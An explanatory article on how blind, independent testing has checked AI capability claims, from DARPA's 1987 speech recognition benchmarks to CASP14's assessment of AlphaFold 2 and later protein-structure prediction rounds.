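# AI capability claims confirmed by blind independent assessment

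## What is a blind independent test, and why did AI researchers adopt it?

A blind independent test of an AI system is one that people outside the developer run or score, using tasks whose answers the developer cannot see until its system has responded. Developers more often test their own work. For example, a company might give its new model 500 public exam questions that come with an answer key, mark the responses itself and announce a score of 90 per cent. Suppose an outside body then writes 500 new questions, shows them to nobody beforehand, gives them to the same model, marks the responses and also arrives at 90 per cent. The company's score may have explanations other than the model's ability, such as the questions having been in its training data, or the company having tried six versions of the model and announced the best result. These explanations are much less likely to account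 for the outside body's score.

The claimant is the company or group that built the system and announces what it can do. The tester is the body that runs or scores the test. A test can be blind or independent without being both. If a company sets aside some of its own questions before training and tries the model on them afterwards, the test is fairly blind but not independent. A university group that scores the company's model on a ten-year-old public exam is running an independent test that isn't blind.

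### Who does what

The word "independent" is imprecise, because outsiders may do all of the jobs in a test or only some of them. Those jobs are setting the tasks, holding the answers, running the system, scoring the output, and deciding which scores to publish.

A speech recognition test from March 1987 shows how mixed the arrangement can be. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was paying several groups to build programs that turn continuous speech into text, and it wanted comparable figures from two of them, Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and BBN, a research firm in Massachusetts. The test used spoken sentences about managing naval resources, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, set out the rules for the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government's measurement laboratory, which became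 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the following year.

| Job | Who did it in March 1987 |
|---|---|
| Setting the tasks | BBN wrote 2,200 sentences, Texas Instruments recorded people reading them, and NBS picked the recordings that would count |
| Holding the answers | NBS sent out the test recordings only in the last week of February, but CMU and BBN already had the text of every sentence |
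| Running the systems | CMU and BBN |
| Scoring the output | CMU and BBN, each free to use its own software; NBS analysed the results afterwards |
| Deciding what to report | NBS's rules required results for all 100 sentences in the test |

The contestants influenced even the choice of recordings, which was NBS's job. For one part of the test, BBN wanted every test speaker to have a full set of 600 training sentences on tape. Not all of the 12 available speakers had finished recording theirs, so this requirement strongly influenced which four NBS chose. CMU preferred sentences that took under six seconds to read aloud, and NBS left out the longer ones for another part of the test. These were reasonable practical requests, and nobody seems to have hidden them.

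CMU and BBN ran their own systems in 1987, which would not have mattered much if they had not had the answers. A claimant without the answers can still add human help or make several attempts, but it cannot check which attempt was right. CMU and BBN knew the sentences and did the first scoring, and CMU reported about a month after BBN. The outsider only picked the recordings and wrote the rules, so DARPA had to trust its contractors for the rest.

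NBS had one stronger check, in which three people travelled to both sites, put on the same model of headset microphone and each read 30 sentences to the machines. Nobody could have studied the recordings in advance because the speakers read live, although the sentences again came from BBN's list. The programs were so slow that they got through only three to five sentences in the half hour set aside for a speaker to read them one at a time and wait for each result.

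### Blind, prospective, retrospective

In a blind test, the claimant cannot see the answers before its system has responded. The tester may know them, as a teacher does when setting an exam. A prospective test is a blind test whose answers are unknown or unpublished when the system responds. Examples include asking a program for the shape of a protein that a laboratory is still working out, or asking it on Friday for Saturday's football scores. A retrospective test uses cases whose answers were already public and may have been in the training data, such as last year's school-leaving exam. A good retrospective score can be honest and reflect real ability, but a reader cannot easily tell ability from recall.

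Testers who cannot wait for real events to supply new answers use a held-out test set, a group of tasks kept from developers so that a score reflects ability on unseen cases. NBS had one by 1988. Pallett (1988) explains in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that NBS thought it wise to leave its "evaluation" recordings unused that June and save them for the future. NBS released some of them for tests in February and October 1989.

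Held-out test sets become less useful as researchers reuse them. The 1987 rules barred contestants from repeatedly running the test recordings to tune their programs, but allowed repeat runs to show the effect of changes such as a different grammar or a different way of modelling the ear. Pallett conceded that these exceptions were broad enough to limit any later use of the recordings, because so much re-running "constitutes training on test material".

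Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a system's training data, and it can happen without bad faith. The speech programs of 1987 could use a grammar, a set of rules about which words may follow which. Without a grammar, a program had to choose among about 1,000 words at every step. With a simple grammar that BBN built from permitted pairs of words, the effective number of choices fell to about 60. Because BBN's list of sentences was finite and both contestants had it, developers had in some cases fitted their grammars to the list, which included the test sentences. A program with such a grammar scores well partly because the grammar already contains information about the test sentences. NBS did not forbid this, but it required each contestant to report results with and without a grammar and to document any use of the list.

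Training a system on the test speakers' voices could contaminate a test, as could training it on the test's words. In May 1988 several DARPA researchers noticed that eight of the twelve speakers in the coming June test also appeared in an older set of recordings, which a group might have used for training. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded the test speakers.

Selective reporting means publishing the best of several attempts, versions or tests and omitting the rest. A firm that tries its model on ten public tests and announces only the four flattering results has reported selectively, even though every number it announces is accurate. With enough attempts, the best result will be well above average by luck alone. The 1987 rules blocked a small version of this by requiring the percentage to cover every sentence in the test, so a contestant could not drop sentences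 that its program had failed to parse or had scored badly on.

Besides limiting what the claimant can see, a tester may also want to blind any human judges by concealing which system produced the work. Graham's account of machine translation contests, written for the OECD, describes both precautions. The organisers give the teams documents freshly gathered online, which the participants have not seen, and large numbers of human assessors then rate the translations in blind tests. The fresh documents guard against contamination, while blinding the assessors guards against favouritism and the influence of a famous name. Blinding does not guard against contamination, because an assessor who doesn't know which system produced a translation will still give high marks to one that the system had memorised. A blinded assessor is also not necessarily independent, since independence means scoring the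 entries without having had a part in building any of them, whatever the assessor knows about them. When scoring is mechanical, as in counting wrong words or seeing who won a game, blinding the assessor matters much less.

### Pierce's complaint

The history behind DARPA's care over the speech tests centers on John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In the mid-1960s he chaired a US National Academy of Sciences committee on computer translation. Its 1966 report found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and advised the government to fund computational linguistics instead (quoted in Hirst, 2013). According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of a founder of modern speech recognition, the report persuaded the government to stop funding translation research.

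In 1969, Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Writing without a committee this time, he compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour."

Pierce made two arguments along with the insults. First, he predicted that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and command of language to take down anybody's speech on any subject. Furui (古井, 2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that reuses Pierce's title, recounts his illustration. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot, because listeners fill in most of what they hear from what they already know. Second, Pierce complained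 that the work was "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything definite from it.

The letter was a poor forecast of what engineers could usefully build. By 2010, Liberman was describing speech recognition and machine translation as workable in many applications, after decades of small improvements and no major breakthrough. The letter's complaint about method was harder to dismiss. Speech researchers in 1969 had no agreed way to tell a program that worked from one that gave a good demonstration, and they were slow to find a way. Kenneth Church, a graduate student in the late 1970s, recalls in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) that evaluation was "not a thing" at the time.

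Liberman judged that the letter did more damage than the report. Bell Laboratories stopped its own speech recognition research. According to Furui, it resumed only some years later, when Itakura, a researcher on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT, took it up. Most other American companies and universities stayed out of the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary in one familiar voice. The large exception was IBM, where Fred Jelinek went in 1972 to work on general dictation.

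The way Jelinek's group worked turned out to answer Pierce. It compared rival algorithms on the same training recordings and the same test recordings, using a measure of error that it had fixed beforehand and a computer could calculate. The group judged a change by whether the error fell, however impressive the theory or charming the demonstration. Liberman calls this procedure "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof".

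### The common task method

In the mid-1980s DARPA made the same practice a condition of its funding, and used it to compare research groups as well as algorithms. Every group in the speech programme worked on the same task, with the same training material, test material and automatic measure, and NBS acted as referee. This arrangement became known as the common task method. Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Church and Hestness doubt that any other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

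Both accounts credit Charles Wayne, a government research manager who, according to Liberman, started the programme at DARPA in 1986. Other sources do not quite fit that date. The foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the San Diego workshop for which NBS had prepared the March tests, names a Commander Sears as manager of the speech programme, and AI Magazine (2020) lists Wayne as a DARPA programme manager only from 1988. Wayne may have shaped the programme from another post before then. Whatever his role, Pallett's notes show that NBS and the contractors settled much of the detail in meetings.

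NBS's role as referee grew quickly, as much for practical reasons as for trust. When NBS went through the output of the March 1987 test, it found that the groups had not agreed on what counted as a word. BBN's program produced "San Diego" as two words where the official list had one, and CMU's sometimes produced "CITRUS-1", a label that apparently marked one pronunciation of "citrus". Scores from the groups' own software were therefore not comparable. By October NBS had written a standard scoring program, drawing on code and ideas from the contractors, and by June 1988 it was sending that program out with 300 test sentences that no earlier test had used. The groups still ran their own systems, but they now had to score them with NBS's program and hand over the raw output.

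NBS made mistakes of its own as referee, and Pallett acknowledged them openly. It had described its choice of sentences as random, but it had usually taken the first 25 on a speaker's tape, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session than at the end. The standard scoring program also aligned a system's words with the speaker's in whatever way gave the lowest error penalty, so it sometimes matched unrelated words. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, measured the effect by simulation. For a very poor system that added 100 spurious words for every 100 spoken and missed 27, the program would report 73 spurious words and practically none missing. For a good system the error was small, with 2.46 spurious words reported per 100 spoken when the true figure was 2.54. Even though the same procedure applied to every system, it would have made weak systems look closer to strong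 ones than they were.

Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel back in kindergarten, but Liberman reports that they came to accept it. Newcomers could enter the field with a task and data already prepared, and different groups could build on one another's results. DARPA could show its funders that error rates were falling each year, even when there was no product to sell. The agency extended the method to text retrieval, summarisation, machine translation and other problems, often with NIST still as the evaluator. NIST's *Past Projects* lists it as the independent evaluator of GALE, a later DARPA programme. NIST tested GALE's translation systems every year by counting the edits needed to make their output fluent and accurate.

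Most of this story comes from insiders. Liberman has worked in DARPA's language programmes since the mid-1980s, and he and Wayne himself wrote the history that AI Magazine published in 2020. Nobody ran a speech programme with the same money but no common task for comparison, so the tests' exact contribution is unknown. AI Magazine's summary gives part of the credit to long-term funding, larger collections of data and faster computers. The more modest claim, that shared tests gave sceptical funders a reason to pay again, is better supported, since Liberman and Church both remember it that way and the funding did return. The tests might not have satisfied Pierce, who wanted scientific understanding to come before engineering, because a falling error rate shows that a program has improved but not why.

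### Hidden answers from nature

Biology gained a blind test of its own in 1994, when John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and modellers try to compute that shape from the chain's sequence. If they test a method on proteins whose shapes are already public, they can adjust it until it gives the right answer, perhaps without noticing. Its success is then little evidence that it will work on other proteins. CASP prevents this by asking for the shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public. CASP describes the result as "an independent mechanism" for assessing such methods, and it bars its assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment that they judge.

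CASP had an advantage over DARPA's early speech tests, in which one of the contestants had written the sentences and both had the list. CASP's answers come from laboratories that are working on the proteins anyway, so when predictions are made there is often no finished answer to leak.

AlphaFold 2, a program from the London company DeepMind, took a blind independent test in 2020, in the fourteenth round of CASP. CASP's organisers name blind testing and independent assessment as its core components (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). DeepMind had tested its earlier program AlphaGo differently, in a public match that it staged itself in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In December 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model o3 on visual puzzles from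 its ARC-AGI test, including some it had never published. Official graders marked some of the mathematics results of 2025 and 2026, while mathematicians or computers checked the proofs for others.

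## How did CASP14 establish what AlphaFold 2 could do?

CASP14, the 2020 round of the protein-prediction experiment, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with structures that laboratories had not yet published. A protein's structure is the positions of its atoms, which laboratories find in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallize a protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the atoms' positions from how the X-rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), they photograph frozen molecules from many angles. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they measure magnetic signals from molecules in solution. Any of these methods can take years, and sometimes they fail. The order of the amino acids in a protein's chain is much easier to obtain, so a program that could calculate the structure from that sequence would save a lot of work.

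Programs that predict protein structures usually use information about related proteins. If a related protein has a known structure, the program can use that structure as a template. Without a template, it can still compare the sequences of related proteins from different species, because two amino acids that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The hardest targets in CASP, called free modelling targets, have no detectable similarity to any known structure.

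### From the laboratory to the assessors

The organisers first asked laboratories to suggest structures they were still working on and expected to make public by mid-September 2020. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 laboratories in 15 countries suggested 65 proteins and protein complexes. The organisers released all of them for prediction, so they had little room to choose proteins that would suit a particular program.

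From 18 May until the end of July, CASP posted the sequences on its website. Most groups had at least three weeks to respond to each one, and they could use "any combination of human knowledge and machine methods", according to CASP's *Registration Instructions*. Automatic servers, which are programs that respond to a sequence without human help, had 72 hours. A group could submit up to five models of each target and had to label one as its first. CASP published the servers' models soon after their deadline, so groups with more time could use them, and several did. AlphaFold 2 did not use them, according to the assessors' reading of the method summaries that groups had to submit.

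Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 97 research groups from 19 countries, which tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions in six categories. The laboratories delivered 52 structures in time, 42 from X-ray crystallography, seven from cryo-EM and three from NMR. The organisers report eight unfinished structures in one paper and eleven in another. They divided the 52 structures into 96 evaluation units because a large protein often consists of several compact parts, called domains, and a program may get every domain right but arrange them wrongly.

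Independent assessors then compared the models with the structures. Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology led the team for high-accuracy models, and Nick Grishin of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center led the team for the hardest targets. CASP told entrants not to contact the assessors directly. The assessors could add new measures, but CASP also wanted results on the old ones where possible, so that everyone could see the effect of any change.

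The assessors saw group numbers instead of names, and DeepMind's models were labelled "group 427", according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, a reprint of a report from *Nature*. The anonymity worked poorly because the models were so much better than everyone else's. "I had guessed it was AlphaFold. Most people had," Lupas told the reporter.

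This probably did little harm, since a computer measured the distances between predicted and actual atoms. But the assessors chose how to combine the measurements into a ranking, and a biased assessor could have picked a formula that favoured DeepMind. In *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021), Grishin's team and one of CASP's organisers checked how much the choice mattered. They tried 25 ways of scoring the hardest targets, and the same seven groups came top in 20 of them. The changes they describe in the other five all affected fifth place or lower.

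CASP is not completely separate from the people it tests. David Baker and Michael Feig, whose groups finished second and fourth in 2020, both sat on its scientific advisory board that year. Any advantage from this would have gone to DeepMind's rivals. CASP published all the submitted models and their scores shortly before the conference that opened on 30 November, so outsiders could repeat the calculations. DeepMind has not shared the predictions it made but didn't submit.

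### What a GDT_TS score measures

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for global distance test total score. It compares only the positions of the alpha carbons, one in each amino acid, which together trace the protein's backbone. A computer lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the largest percentage of alpha carbons that can be brought within 1 ångström of their experimental positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are a little under four ångströms apart.) It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages.

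Suppose a very small protein has 20 amino acids and a model of it gives these results:

| Distance allowed | Alpha carbons within it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| 2 ångströms | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 4 ångströms | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| 8 ångströms | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The GDT_TS is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5.

Now suppose a second model places 18 of the 20 alpha carbons within half an ångström of their true positions, but the last two, at a loose end of the chain, are off by 30 ångströms. It scores 90, because 18 of the 20 are within every distance cutoff. Its average error would be over 3 ångströms, which makes it look much worse than the first model even though nearly all of it is right. CASP prefers GDT_TS to simpler measures of error because a few very large errors don't dominate the score.

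A score above 50 usually means that the backbone has the right overall fold. The organisers treat a score above 90 as competitive with experiment. They reason that even a perfect prediction would not score 100, because experimental structures contain errors too, and that in earlier rounds the trend for the best models reached about 90 on the easiest targets. This argument is rough because it relies on how well older programs did. Measuring how much two laboratories' structures of the same protein differ would be more direct.

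### The scores

Jumper, Evans and colleagues at DeepMind report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021) that AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across 92 of the 96 units. They left out the other four, apparently because CASP reserved them for automatic servers. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of those 92 units and above 70 on 87.

Those two counts use the best of the five models that DeepMind submitted for each target. Choosing the best model after scoring made little difference, since the average was 88.8 for the best of five and 88.0 for the model that DeepMind had ranked first before it knew the scores.

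The organisers similarly counted about two thirds of the units as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy. Their trend line for the best models in 2018, when an earlier AlphaFold also came first, fell to a score of a little over 60 for the most difficult targets. The 2020 line fell only from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. Another group beat AlphaFold 2 on four targets.

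CASP ranks the groups by a different number, the summed z-score, which measures how far a group was ahead of the field. For each unit, CASP calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the GDT_TS scores of every group's first model. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the average. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, a model that scores 90 has a z-score of (90 − 50) / 15, or about 2.7. CASP then removes models more than two standard deviations below the average and recalculates, because a few very bad models would otherwise widen the spread and shrink everyone else's lead. It gives the removed models a z-score of −2 and adds up each group's z-scores over all the units.

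The top of CASP's *TS Analysis*, the official ranking table, looks like this:

| Group | Summed z-score | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 (DeepMind) | 244.0 | 2.65 |
| BAKER | 90.8 | 0.99 |
| BAKER-experimental | 89.0 | 0.97 |
| FEIG-R2 | 72.5 | 0.79 |
| Zhang | 67.9 | 0.74 |

A z-score depends on how the other groups did, so the totals do not mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate as Baker's program. The same model would get a lower z-score in a stronger year. The totals do show that AlphaFold 2 was consistent. CASP also calculates a second total that counts any below-average result as zero, and AlphaFold 2's two totals are the same, so it was not below average on any of the 92 units.

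Summing the scores also keeps a group from gaining by entering only the targets that suit it. One group, FOLDYNE, submitted a model for only one unit and did well, with a z-score of 0.73. It would have ranked sixth by average score per unit, but its total was −181.3 because it got −2 for each of the 91 units it skipped.

### The hardest targets

AlphaFold 2's advantage was greatest where other programs had the least information to work with. In their conference slides, *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann reported that "the harder the target, the larger the lead".

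Kinch and colleagues examined 38 hard units, 23 of them free modelling targets and 15 borderline cases. AlphaFold 2's first models averaged 84.6 on these. The best first model from any other group on each unit averaged 66.5, up from 62 for the top models in 2018. AlphaFold 2 came first on all but two of the 38. It did as well on large proteins as on small ones, whereas in 2018 only models of small proteins had come close to atomic accuracy.

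One of the 38 was ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. The protein has few known relatives, and DeepMind's first search found only 19 related sequences. AlphaFold 2's model scored 87.0. The next best model scored 42.9 and had a strand of the protein in the wrong place. On about 40 per cent of the hard units, however, another group came within 15 per cent of AlphaFold 2's score.

When the CASP14 results came out, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who had entered the competition himself, thought it unlikely that an unusually easy set of targets explained AlphaFold 2's high scores. An easy set would have helped every group, so it can't account for AlphaFold 2's lead of 18 points over the best of all the others combined. The review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* also explains that CASP picks proteins that will strain current programs,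 and that a newly solved structure chosen at random would on average be easier to predict.

### Structures that nobody had

The results were good enough to make the assessors suspicious. In *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem*, his opening slides for the conference, Moult (2020) quoted Grishin as saying that the group was "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". CASP's rules could not entirely exclude cheating, because some laboratories had finished structures while the predictions were coming in, and somebody could have passed one on.

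The best answer to this suspicion came from seven targets for which laboratories had collected data but could not work out a structure. CASP would normally have abandoned these targets, but this time the organisers sent the laboratories AlphaFold 2's models, which they used to solve four of the seven structures. The other three seem to have failed because of poor data. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-EM structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) collects the laboratories' accounts. DeepMind's team is among the paper's authors, but the laboratories wrote the accounts of their own proteins.

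The models helped because X-ray crystallography records only part of what researchers need to locate a protein's atoms. A detector measures the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is roughly the timing of its waves. In molecular replacement, researchers use a computer to try to fit a model that resembles the protein into the crystal, then take the missing phases from the model. A model that is wrong in too many details gives no clear fit, so the laboratory's data tests the prediction. Nobody could have prepared for this test, because the structure was still unknown.

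A group in Hamburg had been working for several years on FoxB, a bacterial protein involved in taking up iron. The researchers had traced 60 to 70 per cent of its backbone and then made no progress for a year. They tried more than 30 models from CASP's automatic servers, many with the right overall fold. None of those models worked, but AlphaFold 2's did. FoxB holds two iron-containing units called haem groups, and the model had the amino acids that bind them in the right positions, even though CASP had supplied only the protein's sequence and the model contained no haem.

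Lupas had a similar experience with Af1503, a protein from a heat-loving microbe. His own department had spent a decade trying everything else to solve its structure. "The model from group 427 gave us our structure in half an hour", he told *Nature*. Lupas was the assessor for high-accuracy models and also benefited from one, which is slightly awkward, but his X-ray data would have revealed a bad model regardless of his opinion of it.

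The other two cases were less dramatic. A team studying a large viral enzyme had built about 90 per cent of it by hand and used the models to finish the job. One of the enzyme's five chains had no known relatives, and AlphaFold 2 predicted both of its domains correctly but arranged them wrongly. In San Diego, researchers working on an enzyme from gut bacteria thought they would probably have solved its structure eventually without AlphaFold 2. A later analysis also found that models from other groups would have worked for some of the unsolved targets. The four successes are good evidence that AlphaFold 2's models were accurate, but weaker evidence that only AlphaFold 2 could have produced them.

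The models also revealed an error in a structure a laboratory had already solved. Osnat Herzberg's group at the University of Maryland had determined the structure of part of a protein that a virus uses to attach to bacteria, but one spot in the X-ray data did not fit it. AlphaFold 2's model differed from theirs at two nearby amino acids, each of which can bend the chain in two ways. The group had chosen the wrong way for both. Correcting them shifted 20 amino acids along the chain, and the misfit disappeared.

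Without experimental structures to compare with, experts might not have recognised the best predictions. Earlier in 2020, the CASP community had jointly modelled ten proteins of the Covid-19 virus whose structures nobody knew. The organisers chose among the entries using many groups' programs for estimating a model's accuracy. The programs' rankings differed, and only one program ranked an AlphaFold model first, for only one protein. Laboratories later solved two of the ten structures, and AlphaFold's models of them were by far the most accurate. The organisers suspect that some of the programs gave AlphaFold's models lower scores because they looked so unlike everyone else's.

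### When the prediction and the experiment disagreed

Two of AlphaFold 2's worst scores were for proteins that laboratories had studied by NMR. NMR gives a large set of measurements, many of them distances between pairs of atoms, and researchers calculate a shape that fits them. A low score could therefore mean that either the prediction or the calculated shape was wrong.

In *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared every group's models with the NMR measurements. For target T1029, the best model from any group scored only 47 against the laboratory's structure, but AlphaFold 2's model fitted the measurements better than that structure did. They reanalysed the data using the model as a guide, and the model scored 89 against the revised structure.

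That figure is partly circular, since the model had helped produce the structure it was then compared with. However, *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that the revised structure also did better on other measures of quality, which provides some separate support.

For another NMR target, a very flexible protein called T1027, however, the laboratory's structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold 2's. The organisers suggest that AlphaFold 2 may have predicted one of the several shapes that the protein takes. *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* raises the possibility that AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for proteins in solution because it learned from crystal structures. A couple of targets are too few to settle the question.

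The other low scores came from chains that belong to larger assemblies. AlphaFold 2 scored lowest among these, about 50, on part of a bacterial flagellum, the whip-like tail that some bacteria use to swim. Many copies of this protein interlock in the tail, and each bends its neighbours. The organisers excuse the error because nobody had told the entrants how the copies fit together. That is fair to the entrants, but a biologist studying the protein in a living bacterium would still have had the wrong shape.

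### Did people help the program?

DeepMind entered CASP14 in the "human" category, which allows both human judgement and computation, and did not enter an automatic server. CASP therefore scored the team and its program together. On the most sceptical reading, expert biologists might have done the difficult parts by hand.

Jumper and colleagues report that one researcher at a time, on a weekly rota, ran AlphaFold 2 and checked each prediction for warning signs, such as low confidence or overlapping parts of the chain. The team submitted almost all the predictions to CASP as the program had produced them, but made substantial changes to three.

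The largest change was for an enzyme with 2,180 amino acids, which CASP had released both whole and in pieces. The program did badly on some pieces because it found few related sequences for them, and it also did badly on very long chains. The researchers searched for sequences related to the whole enzyme, predicted the pieces again with the extra information, and used several of the results as templates for the full chain. The score for one piece rose from 16.6 to 83.3.

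Across all the units, though, the interventions raised the average for first models by only 1.14 points, from about 87 to 88. DeepMind would still have been far ahead of everyone else without them. DeepMind also improved the program during CASP14, partly to fix its problems with long chains. When the team ran the final version on every target with no human help, it came within 0.01 points of DeepMind's submissions.

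DeepMind reported these figures itself, and the last one comes from a program it had improved using its experience with these same targets. They are still enough to rebut most of the objection, because the true effect of human skill would have to be many times what DeepMind reports to be the main cause of the result. CASP could have settled the question if DeepMind had also entered a server, which would have had to return its predictions within 72 hours. The time limit was probably not the obstacle, because DeepMind says every prediction was ready within a day.

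### The missing methods

CASP expects speakers at its conference to describe their methods in about as much detail as a published paper would, and the organisers acknowledge that DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 2 did not reach that level. They also say that CASP cannot in practice force anyone to hand over code or data. Many participants were academics who had published their own methods for years, and DeepMind's 2018 program had drawn directly on their ideas, so the delay in describing AlphaFold 2 fully caused some resentment.

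The complaint does not affect the scores, because CASP can compare predictions with structures without knowing how anyone made them. But until DeepMind published, nobody else could run the program on a protein of their choosing or find out which of its new features mattered.

DeepMind published a full description of AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and released extensive code. By then Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which used similar deep learning methods, and had opened a public server for it. The organisers reported that RoseTTAFold's accuracy was similar to AlphaFold 2's. This is the nearest thing to an independent replication, and it suggests that the result did not depend on methods known only to DeepMind. It is weaker evidence than the CASP14 scores because Baker's group reported the accuracy of its own program after CASP14 had ended.

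The organisers doubt the delay held the field back much. After the 2018 round, DeepMind took many months to publish the details of the first AlphaFold and released no code, yet by 2020 several groups had overtaken it and the best public servers had roughly matched it.

### Was the problem solved?

On the first day of the conference, DeepMind announced the result in *AlphaFold* (2020), subtitled "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The people who ran and entered the test agreed, with qualifications. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, said, "In some sense the problem is solved." AlQuraishi said that "the core problem has arguably been solved". The organisers later wrote in their formal verdict that the problem was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins".

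Some scientists objected that this was not the protein folding problem, because a protein folds without information about its relatives in other species, while AlphaFold 2 uses the relatives' sequences. The organisers replied that these sequences mattered much less than they used to. Among the free modelling targets of 2016 and 2018, the best models were clearly worse for proteins with few known relatives, but this pattern disappeared in 2020. DeepMind's tests on a larger set of proteins did find that accuracy dropped below about 30 related sequences, although the program sometimes succeeded with a single sequence. The objection has some force, but it applies to a minority of proteins.

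A second objection is that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein gets there. This goes back to a 1968 argument that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them at random, so it must follow a specific pathway. On this view, a solution would have to include the pathway. The organisers think the argument is mistaken because a protein loses energy steadily as it folds, much as a ball rolls downhill, and this is enough to guide it. They add that biologists have designed many new proteins that fold properly, without designing any pathway for them.

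That reply shows that a program can predict the shape without the pathway. It doesn't help someone who wants to know how proteins fold, and the organisers admit some unease that nobody quite knows what the program is doing. CASP14 collected only finished shapes, so it could not have tested an explanation of folding. Pierce made a similar complaint about speech recognition.

The words "single" and "ordered" exclude a lot of biology, because many proteins, or parts of them, never settle into one shape, and most proteins work attached to other molecules. CASP14 also tested predictions of complexes of several proteins, where the organisers saw only a small improvement since 2018. One target was a protein from the chickenpox virus with an antibody bound to it. The virus protein was fairly easy to predict because scientists already knew the structures of its relatives. But no group placed the antibody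 correctly, and the laboratory that supplied the target concluded that only an experiment could show how the two fit together.

Later judgements of AlphaFold 2 make similar exceptions. Paul Adams, a structural biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who writes molecular modelling software, said in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* that "AlphaFold changed everything and nothing." *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures*, a paper from 2025, calls the folding problem "not completely solved". Among the things it lists that AlphaFold 2 handles badly or not at all are proteins with several stable shapes, movement in solution and the effects of certain single mutations. Newer programs have since taken on some of AlphaFold 2's weaknesses, including complexes.

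## Do claims hold up when the answers do not yet exist?

In a prospective test, the system cannot have memorised the answers because nobody has published them when it responds. An easier approach is to test the system on cases published after its training cut-off, the date after which no new material entered its training data. This is still a retrospective test, since the answers are already public, and the cut-off removes only some of the risk of memorisation.

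Suppose a company says that its program's training data ends in December, and tests the program on 200 protein structures published between March and June. Some laboratories may have described their structures in preprints the previous autumn, which could be in the training data. The company's staff can look up all 200 answers, so they can try several versions of the program and announce the one that does best. If the program can search the internet, it may find the structures during the test. Outsiders also usually can't verify when the training data ends.

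CASP avoids these problems by asking laboratories to keep their structures confidential. For CASP17, the 2026 round, it told them not to release papers, preprints, database entries or conference materials about the structures until the modelling had finished.

A target in a prospective test may still resemble something in the training data. A new protein may have a close relative with a published structure, and a program that has learned the relative's shape can reproduce most of the answer without having seen it. This is fine for a laboratory that works on well-known protein families, but it is weak evidence of how the program will do on an unfamiliar one. The later rounds of CASP included both kinds of target, and the results differed greatly between them.

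### Single proteins after AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's own staff achieved its 2020 result on one set of proteins, so it could have been a one-off. CASP15 in 2022 and CASP16 in 2024 tested the same technology on new, unpublished structures, and most of the people using it were outside DeepMind. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organise CASP, describes both rounds. In 2024, 110 research groups from 22 countries tested 200 methods on 101 targets, and most of the methods used some version of AlphaFold.

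The best scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024. Yang-Server topped the official 2024 ranking, CASP's *groups analysis*, with an average GDT_TS of 87.6, and the next three entries were within about half a point. AlphaFold 2 had averaged 88.0 in 2020, on different proteins. Yang-Server's lead over the field was much smaller than AlphaFold 2's had been, with an average z-score of 0.43 compared with 2.65, because nearly everybody now had similar tools.

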